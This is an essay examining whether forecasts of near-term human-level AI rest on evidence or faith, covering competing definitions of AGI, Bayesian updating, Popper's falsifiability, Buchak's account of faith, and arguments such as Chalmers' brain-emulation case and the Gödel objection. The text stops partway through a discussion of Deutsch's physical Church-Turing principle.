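# Is near-term human-level AI supported by evidence or a matter of faith?

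## What is being claimed about machines with human-level intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers and companies disagree about how near such a machine is and whether one already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Some researchers who had been working towards AGI before companies adopted the term were unconvinced. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes one of them, Joscha Bach, who holds that a truly intelligent system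 would learn much better from far less reading. Another, Ben Goertzel, had used Astra and found it faster than himself but without a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models.

"Strong AI" is an older label with two meanings. Most people use it for AGI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), for instance, calls the lack of a precise definition of intelligence a fundamental problem in strong AI, and it aims to measure how well a machine performs. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the phrase in 1980, used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His Chinese room argument attacks that thesis. AGI could exist even if Searle's strong AI were false, because a machine might do everything people do without understanding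 any of it. Conversely, a program with the mind of a mouse would have a mind without being AGI. So an argument that computers lack understanding does not by itself show any limit on what they can do.

### Four claims that travel together

People who say that human-level AI is near usually have four claims in mind. The possibility claim is that some physically possible machine could have human-level general intelligence. The buildability claim is that people could in practice build such a machine. The method claim is that scaling up and refining present methods is enough to build it. The date claim is that it will exist soon, which usually means within about ten years, or, in the extreme version, that it already exists.

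A person can accept one of these claims and doubt the next. For example, a biologist may agree that human-level machine intelligence is possible, because the brain is a physical system and so matter can be arranged to think, but doubt that human engineers will ever find another arrangement that does.

Many AI researchers believe that human-level AI can be built but do not believe that current methods will produce it. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts that bigger models trained on more data gained striking abilities, but denies that more of the same leads to general intelligence. He objects that although a large model covers more tasks, people still choose its structure and tune its settings. Part of his standard looks too strict, since he wants a system that changes its own structure to suit the problem, and even a human brain does not become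 a different kind of learner for each new task. His position is still coherent, because he proposes a different method for reaching general intelligence.

The claim that larger versions of today's models would reach human level is separate from the claim that human-level AI will arrive soon. An engineer may accept the first claim but expect that building the power stations, making the chips and raising the money will take thirty years. Another may doubt that larger models would be enough and still expect human-level AI within the decade, because someone could find a new method by then.

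Arguments about AGI go wrong when they use evidence for one claim to support another. Human brains are good evidence that intelligence is physically possible, but they cannot help with the date, because they would be the same if AGI were two centuries away. Rising test scores bear on the method claim, but they bear on the date only when combined with an assumption about how long the rise will last. Sceptics make the same mistake when they offer a chatbot's silly error as proof that no machine could think. The error is evidence about that chatbot and perhaps about the way its developers built it.

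### What the present methods are

The method claim is mostly about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which here means a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the network a passage, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Agüera y Arcas's case for early AGI, as Musser reports it, rests on the idea that a model has to learn a good deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word well across all kinds of text.

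Developers then train the model further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the learner gets a signal of how well it did but no correct answer to copy. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a simple example. In each round, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The player doesn't know whether the coins are fair. If they are, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a player who keeps track of the results will switch to guessing zero or two. An LLM might write many attempts at a mathematics problem while a program checks the final answers, and training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The method suits work that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and code.

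A model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training. The model appears to remember things during a conversation because the software feeds text back to it as input. This matters a great deal for whether such a system can learn a job.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Khaama Press reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do this arithmetic. "Scaling" means increasing parameters, data and compute together.

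To compare the results, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures performance on those tasks and may overstate the underlying ability, most plainly when the questions or answers were in the training data (contamination). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. It usually treats success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability.

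### Five definitions and what each would count as success

Legg and Hutter gathered informal definitions of intelligence from experts and boiled them down to one idea, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play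 chess, which is a single, fairly complicated environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher.

The scale does not define a human level. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score so highly compared with some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain serves the human senses. No one can compute the score exactly, because no program can find *K* in every case. Legg and Veness, who worked on an approximation, concede that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the hypothetical score to describe what progress means, but no one can use it to determine when AGI has arrived.

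OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Success would be measured by the work employers could hand over to such systems. Hendrycks and colleagues object to conflating intelligence with making money, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. This is a strong objection to the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. It is weaker against the charter, because a system can't outperform people at most kinds of work without being able to do that work.

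François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its initial knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks. Chollet rejects skill itself as the measure because developers can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited practice, and neither shows that the system could cope with anything else. A machine would meet this standard for human-level intelligence if it acquired skills across the human range of tasks as efficiently as people do, starting from comparable innate knowledge, such as that objects persist or that some things pursue goals.

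Chollet also denies that there is a universal scale of intelligence like the one Legg and Hutter propose. He argues that human intelligence is general only in the way an athlete's body is, which is adaptable on Earth but useless on Venus. People easily find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore treats generality as a matter of degree, though he allows that machines might in theory match or exceed the human degree of it.

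A machine's level of ability is separate from its breadth. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already built a grid on this distinction in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One axis separates narrow from general systems. The other rises from "Emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" and "Virtuoso" (the 90th and 99th percentiles) to "Superhuman". They placed the LLMs of 2023 at Emerging AGI. Competent AGI, a system at the median or better on most cognitive tasks, comes closest to what people usually mean by AGI. The grid doesn't specify which tasks to test. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses this with a taxonomy of the human cognitive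 abilities that an AGI should match.

A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Ten abilities carry ten points each, among them mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more informative than the totals. The pass mark of 100% is also high, because it requires mastery of everything on the list, and many adults whose general intelligence nobody doubts would miss it.

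### A theorem prover that cannot learn a job

Suppose a system proves theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. A firm gives it an ordinary office job and a month to learn the products, the customers and how things work there, but it performs no better at the end of the month than on the first day.

| Definition | Pass mark | Is the system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | None, only a higher or lower score | No verdict |
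| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most valuable work | Probably not |
| Chollet | Human efficiency in acquiring skills across the human range | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks ("Competent") | Arguable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | No, 90% at most |

Legg and Hutter's formula gives very little weight to environments that take a very long program to describe. A month in an office is one of these, so failing at it barely lowers a system's score. The defect behind that failure would probably lower the score more in simple environments where a useful pattern takes a long time to appear.

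Under the charter, the answer depends on how much paid work requires people to learn as they go. Most of it seems to. But if employers reorganised work so that every task came with complete written instructions, the defect would matter less. A definition of intelligence that depends on how employers organise work is strange, but it is reasonable for a company that wants to know when its product will change the economy.

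By Chollet's definition, the theorems do little to offset the failure, because the skill they show may come from an enormous quantity of training. Proofs far from anything in the training data would be some evidence of intelligence, but an outside evaluator who could not inspect that data would struggle to identify them. The definition from Morris and colleagues is harder to apply. "Most cognitive tasks" allows a few failures, but the tasks a general system must handle include learning new skills. The system might pass if learning counts as one task among hundreds, but it fails if learning is treated as the ability through which people acquire the rest.

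Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated almost exactly this case, warning that a system with a total of 90% and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also changes how the ability scores are combined, arguing that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. The choice of average can greatly change the total. Nine perfect scores and one zero have an arithmetic mean of 90%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero.

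Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on Morris-type levels, ability profiles and skill-acquisition efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for the models of late 2026. The differences between the verdicts are harder to dismiss, because the same evidence was used for every definition.

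Part of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is therefore about which of these quantities should be called AGI, and further test results won't settle that part. Evidence can help settle the rest. People who disagree about whether to call the theorem prover AGI can still agree that it failed to learn the job, and they can give the next model the same month to learn it. The theorem prover falls short of AGI in the ordinary sense, because learning unfamiliar work is one of the most common cognitive tasks adults perform.

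## What it means to hold a belief on faith rather than evidence

Critics of AGI forecasts often say that the forecasters are acting on faith. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) raised this criticism with David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who thought AGI was perhaps five years away. Krueger replied that the criticism was backwards, and that the idea that AGI won't come was the article of faith.

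"Faith" can mean at least four things in this argument. Imagine four people who all expect AGI by 2035. Maya likes the idea and has never looked into it, so she believes it without evidence. Ben says he is certain, though the evidence he has studied justifies only a one-in-three chance. Clara would take anything that happened as a sign that AGI was coming, so no observation could change her mind. Dev thinks AGI is fairly likely and has put his savings into a company that makes AI chips. He has committed to leaving them there whatever he reads, and has stopped looking for evidence that might change that decision.

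A person can have one of these faults without the others. Dev may have weighed the evidence well before he invested, and Maya might drop her belief the first time someone argued with her.

Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that there is no evidence that AGI is inevitable and just around the corner. In effect, she accuses believers of being like Maya. Whether she is right depends on what counts as evidence. In *Tania Lombrozo part 2* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), the biologist Jerry Coyne discusses faith as confident belief without evidence that would convince every reasonable person. Almost no confident forecast about technology could meet that standard, and a forecast that AGI is a century away couldn't either.

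### How an observation should change a person's confidence

A less demanding standard comes from probability theory. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on a person's confidence:

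$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds she gave the claim before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will exist within ten years. A new model then succeeds at a difficult task. They would have put the chance of this success at 90% if AGI is that near and at 30% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

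$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 = \frac{3}{4}$$

Odds of 3 to 4 mean three chances in seven, or about 43%. Her confidence has more than doubled, but she should still think AGI is more likely than not to take longer than ten years.

Anyone who would count a success as evidence for a claim has to count a failure as evidence against it. If the model had failed, she would have had to lower her odds that AGI is near. The chance of failure was 10% if AGI is near and 70% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of one seventh, so her odds would have fallen to 1 to 28, or about 3%.

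Now suppose that the new model beats the previous one by a few points on a familiar test, and that she had thought this 95% likely whether or not AGI is near. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds stay at 1 to 4 and she has no reason to change her mind about AGI. A chatbot's silly mistake often gives her no reason either, because people who think AGI is near also expect such mistakes.

By this standard, Vallor's claim looks too strong. Some of what AI systems have done is surely a little more probable if AGI is ten years away than if it is a hundred years away, so it is evidence for the shorter timeline. It may be very weak evidence, so a more plausible accusation is that believers are overconfident, like Ben.

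It is also harder to prove. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99 and sees the same difficult success ends with odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. She and the person at 43% both followed the rule and disagree only because they started with different odds. The philosopher Lara Buchak points out in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012) that a man may have perfectly consistent degrees of belief and still think that aliens abducted him. Consistent beliefs can still be unreasonable, so people have to defend their starting odds too, for instance by showing how often similar predictions came true.

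Even with reasonable starting odds, a person can become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise odds of 1 to 4 to 27 to 4, or a probability of 87%. But if three tests measure nearly the same skill, a model that has passed one will probably pass the others whether AGI is near or not. The later passes then have likelihood ratios close to 1, and the probability should be not much above the 43% justified by the first pass alone.

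### Beliefs that no observation could disturb

In *Science*, a lecture on how scientific theories differ from other theories, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive people's behaviour. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

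Popper complained that Adler's theory could explain any behavior. By that theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who risks his life to save the child also feels inferior but needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Neither act is more probable if the theory is true than if it is false, so even a thousand such cases would not change the probability that the theory is true.

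Popper contrasts this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that light from stars close to the sun would bend by an amount astronomers could calculate beforehand. Almost nobody would have expected this without the theory. If the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 had found no bending, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when the prediction was risky in this way. He would not have explained this with Bayes' rule because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he denied that science uses induction at all. But the two approaches agree here, since a risky prediction that comes true has a high likelihood ratio.

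The claim that somebody will build AGI one day cannot be refuted, because however many years pass without AGI, somebody could still build it later. A single machine would refute the sceptic's claim that nobody will ever build AGI, provided that the sceptic has said what sort of machine would count. A prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain date can also be refuted, once the person making it has specified the year and defined AGI.

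Even when a claim can be tested, some of its supporters may keep believing it whatever the result. Buchak considers a woman who is certain that her friend keeps secrets and who therefore doesn't treat a report of his gossiping as evidence against him. In Bayes' rule, her prior odds are infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by any likelihood ratio above zero. Other people protect a theory after it has failed. Popper says that when some of Marx's predictions about the coming revolution proved false, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

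Popper thought scientists could keep a theory after a first contrary result, because the result itself may be mistaken, but he wanted them to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. It is therefore hard to tell from a single revised forecast whether the forecaster is protecting a belief or learning from experience. It is much easier if the forecaster put on record beforehand what would change their mind.

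### Commitments that stop the search for evidence

Buchak thinks that real faith is more like Dev's attitude than Clara's. She rejects the idea that people who have faith in a friend or in God believe more strongly than they think the evidence warrants, because faith is common and it is hard to imagine someone recognising that his confidence is excessive and keeping it anyway. She also denies that faith is certainty, since people who act on faith usually feel that they are taking a risk, and there is no risk in betting on something certain.

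On her account, a person has faith in a claim when they meet two conditions. First, they do something that will turn out better than an alternative if the claim is true, and worse if it is false. Second, they would rather commit to doing it now than look at more evidence before deciding. Suppose a man finds an envelope that he knows contains evidence about whether his wife has been unfaithful. If he has faith in her, he leaves it shut. He may still open it for some other reason, such as to convince a suspicious relative, as long as what he finds won't affect what he does.

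This kind of faith can be reasonable even when the claim is probably false. In one of Buchak's examples, a risky act is worth 10 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, while a safe act is worth 1 either way. The risky act has the higher expected value if the claim is more than 10% likely to be true. AI companies may be in a similar position. Heaven describes a partnership between OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia worth up to $100 billion. A company could sensibly make such an investment even if it thought AGI would probably not arrive soon, provided the possible reward was large enough or the computers would earn money anyway. Enormous investments therefore do not show that the investors have strong evidence, or even that they are confident.

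Buchak argues that whether it is also sensible to stop looking for evidence depends on how harmful a delay would be and how conclusive any bad news might be. A company that would lose its place in the queue for chips by waiting, and could learn only something ambiguous in the meantime, may as well go ahead, but it would be foolish to refuse a cheap and decisive test. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), Buchak adds that people who keep such commitments when contrary evidence appears can finish long, risky projects that they might otherwise abandon.

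Coyne calls this attempt to reconcile faith with rationality a "semantic trick". He has a point, because critics who accuse others of relying on faith are usually complaining about what those people believe. Buchak's argument may excuse an executive who builds a data centre before he knows whether it will produce AGI, but it doesn't excuse him for then telling the public that AGI is certain.

### The comparison with conspiracy theories and religion

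Heaven gives three marks of a conspiracy theory: it is flexible enough for people to keep believing it when things don't go as planned, it promises a better future to those who uncover hidden truths, and it offers salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks belief in AGI just about has all three, but he says it is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the remarkable results many believers have achieved. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are harsher. They call AGI a vague term that helps technology magnates avoid accountability while collecting billions, and they say its adherents are waiting for a benevolent "robot god" to rescue humanity.

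Some hopes for AI resemble religious beliefs. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI, whose enthusiasts hoped to copy their minds into machines and become immortal. But a person can believe that AGI will arrive soon, say by 2035, without expecting immortality or a heavenly new world.

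In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot infers from the similarity between AI warnings and ancient prophecies that the warnings matter less for policy than as expressions of old anxieties. This doesn't follow, because how someone came to hold a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. A passenger may be afraid to board a plane because of a bad dream, and the engine may still be faulty. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for the common pattern behind predictions that technology will destroy civilisation, but accepts that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. Still, if most predictions of this kind have failed, a new one should start with a low probability, which evidence about the technology can then raise.

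In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. He warns that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* This is a good reason to question the companies' power, but it would still be one if AGI really were five years away, so it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong or rests on faith.

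Incentives weaken testimony, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. A senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street if it were any further off, and there would be little point in joining if it were almost here. If such an executive would announce that AGI was near with 95% probability when it was and 90% probability when it wasn't, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should raise that to only about 21% after the announcement. The announcement isn't evidence that AGI is far away either, since the executive would be no more likely to make it in that case.

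Many people who say that AGI is near sincerely believe it. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* grants that there are plenty of true believers with strong credentials, while arguing that awe attracts funding. Sincerity makes a person's testimony more useful, but an AI company probably attracts people who already think that AGI is near, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among people who weren't selected for their views. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, he at least had no employer's product to promote. Philip Ball complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the press assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Developers may know about systems that the public hasn't seen, but outsiders can judge for themselves any claim that rests on public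 evidence.

The critics also make some claims about evidence, and these bear more directly on whether AGI is near. Heaven's best example is the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Enthusiasts were disappointed, but they postponed their predicted dates for AGI rather than doubting that it was attainable or that LLMs could lead to it. Heaven connects this with Jeremy Cohen's research on People Unlimited, an Arizona group whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that every death was a suicide.

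A forecaster who postpones a date may be responding to evidence rather than relying on faith. If he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and lowered this to 35% after a disappointing release, his best guess would move to a later year, as Bayes' rule requires. It is more suspicious if he says every year, just as confidently, that AGI is five years away. Heaven's objection is also strong against anyone who would have taken a spectacular GPT-5 as evidence that LLMs lead to AGI but treated the disappointing one as no evidence either way.

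Hanna and Bender add that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mostly suit the organisations trying to build it. Popper described this kind of danger in soothsayers, who predict things so vaguely that their predictions can hardly fail. Hanna and Bender's complaint is fair against people who announce that AGI is here or nearly here without saying what they mean by it, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who specifies the tasks, the level of performance and the year.

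### Moving standards and other faults of sceptics

Krueger qualified his reply to Heaven, saying that nobody knows for sure but that there is no obvious reason why AGI won't come. The lack of an obvious obstacle supports the claim that AGI is possible, but it only weakly supports a five-year forecast, because plenty of things that nobody has shown to be impossible still won't happen in the next five years. A sceptic who gives near-term AGI low odds for this reason isn't relying on faith.

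A better complaint from believers is that sceptics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Ball notes that early AI researchers thought playing chess was a good hallmark of human-like intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Ball describes the victory as number-crunching by a machine IBM had built for the job. Something similar may have happened with the Turing test, which a computer passes if people can't distinguish it from a human in conversation. In May 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego reported the first empirical evidence that a modern AI system could pass it, and CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) remarks on how little public discussion followed.

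It can be right to drop a standard after a machine meets it. Playing chess well was evidence of general intelligence only while people believed that a machine needed general intelligence to do it. Deep Blue showed that this belief was false, so playing chess well became almost no evidence of general intelligence. A sceptic can argue the same about the Turing test, because a system that learns from an enormous amount of human writing might imitate human conversation even if it couldn't learn an ordinary job.

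A sceptic who drops a standard after a machine meets it does have to give a reason. "A machine has done it, so it can't require intelligence" doesn't count, because no machine could ever pass a test under that rule. Sceptics could discount Deep Blue because it was built only to play chess, but that explanation is less convincing for a single system that writes code, proves theorems and answers questions about law. A sceptic who has had to drop one standard after another should also become somewhat less confident that the next will hold, even if each decision was reasonable.

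Some sceptical arguments make it hard to see what could count as evidence. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) dismisses the Turing test because it measures only whether a machine can convince people. It also dismisses a recent mathematical result because people believe the AI took it from researchers who had almost solved the problem. Either objection could be correct, and a copied solution would show very little. But the accusation of copying needs its own evidence, and it can't explain results that nobody else was close to reaching. The article also calls AGI suspect because people can't agree on what intelligence is. This disagreement is a reason to choose a definition before testing a machine, not to expect the machine to fail.

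Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* replies to a *Nature* article claiming that LLMs already have enough breadth and depth to be AGI. It argues that the AI industry uses language to "forge the evidence" of thought. This objection is reasonable when a chatbot says that it is curious or afraid, because a program trained on human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it had any feelings. The objection does not apply to a valid proof, because the proof is valid whatever happened inside the model that wrote it.

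Sceptics have incentives as well. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article, and a writer known for calling AGI a myth would find it hard to change his mind. Sceptics can also stop looking for evidence, as Dev did. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found it useless and planned the next ten years of her career without checking again has made the same kind of commitment as Dev. If she is wrong, she may lose more than the hour she would have spent trying a newer model.

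## Whether a physical brain implies that a machine could match it

David Krueger's remark that there is no obvious reason why AGI won't come leaves it to sceptics to find an obstacle. There is also a positive argument that AGI is possible. The brain is a physical object and it produces human intelligence, so a machine that did what the brain does would be as intelligent as a person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this reasoning into premises, so that critics can say exactly which step they reject. He called it the emulation argument:

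1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly AGI. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Possible obstacles include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate bans.

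Premise 2 is partly a prediction about engineering. Someone who only wants to defend the possibility claim can replace it with the weaker premise that some physically possible machine could emulate the brain. Most of the philosophical objections still apply to this version.

The strength of the argument depends on what counts as a machine. If any artificial physical system counts, including one assembled from living cells, then anyone who accepts premise 1 will find the conclusion hard to reject, because an artificial copy of a brain would be enough. If the machine has to be a digital computer, premise 2 needs a further argument about what computers can simulate.

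### Is the brain a machine?

Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine in his sense. A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons. If their combined effect is strong enough, the neuron fires an electrical pulse, called a spike, which makes it release chemicals onto other neurons. Each of these steps looks like ordinary chemistry and electricity.

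A dualist, who thinks that the mind is not physical, can reject this premise, but only with a strong form of dualism. Chalmers accepts the argument even though he is a milder dualist who thinks that consciousness involves something beyond the physical properties of the brain. For the argument to fail, a nonphysical mind would have to change what neurons do in a way that no machine could copy. Some neurons would then fire, or fail to fire, when the physical causes acting on them should have produced the opposite result.

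Chalmers thinks there is little evidence that anything outside physics affects the brain, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. That seems right. Nobody has recorded every physical influence on a neuron in a thinking person, so neuroscientists haven't directly ruled out a small nonphysical influence. But they haven't needed one to explain anything they have observed, and physical explanations have worked well without one everywhere else.

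### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can't be machines because of a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. For any formal system *F* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. He also showed that if *F* could prove *G*, it would contradict itself. So if *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

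Lucas applied this to any machine that supposedly matches a human mathematician. The statements the machine can prove form a system *F*. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true, but the machine can't prove *G*. Lucas concluded that no machine can match the mathematician, because the same argument applies to every machine.

The trouble is the phrase "if *F* is consistent". A machine of this kind can follow Gödel's reasoning as well, and prove that its own consistency would make *G* true:

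$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

Here Con(*F*) is the statement that *F* is consistent, and the symbol ⊢ means that *F* proves what follows it. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. She may have good reasons to believe this about a short list of axioms in a textbook. But a system that captured everything a human mathematician could ever accept would be enormously complicated, and she would have no obvious way of checking it. Experts can be wrong even about short lists. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in 1902.

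The physicist Roger Penrose developed the Gödel argument further and concluded that no computation could simulate human thinking. He suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. This is an objection to premise 2, at least if the emulating machine is an ordinary computer. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. If neurons use such a quantum process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too.

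He answers Hubert Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI research, denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but his view is consistent with the brain being another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units.

The reply to Penrose leaves AGI possible, but if he is right, no digital computer will ever achieve it, and every current LLM runs on digital computers. His objection concerns what machines can do as well as what they experience, since it implies that people can recognise mathematical truths that a computer never could. Failing to recognise a few peculiar sentences of arithmetic wouldn't by itself prevent a computer from matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Penrose would answer that the failure comes from a general lack of understanding. But that wider claim rests on the Gödel argument, which works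 only if mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent.

### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

People often defend premise 2 with the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936. Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method, which is a procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper, using a finite number of exact instructions and no insight. Nobody can prove the thesis formally, because "effective method" is an informal idea, but almost everyone accepts it.

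The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. It concerns what a person can work out by following instructions, so it doesn't imply that a Turing machine can reproduce everything that a storm, a stomach or a brain does. Someone who uses the thesis to argue that the brain is computable because it is physical would also need to show that a Turing machine can reproduce the brain's physical processes.

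The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, supplied the missing step as a separate principle about physics, which states that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any physical system that can be realised with finite resources. The computer must work by finite means, meaning that at each step only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the change can be written down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it, even statistically, from the real system.

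This standard is so demanding that a Turing machine would fail it in Newtonian physics. There, a ball can be at any point along a continuous line. There are more such points than there are finite strings of symbols, so most positions have no exact description that anyone could write on the tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He showed that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with a finite number of states that a measurement could tell apart.

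To argue that real systems are like this, Deutsch turned to the theory of black holes. If that theory is correct, the number of distinguishable states of anything inside a surface of area *A* is at most

$$N(A) = \exp\left(\frac{A c^3}{4 \hbar G}\right)$$

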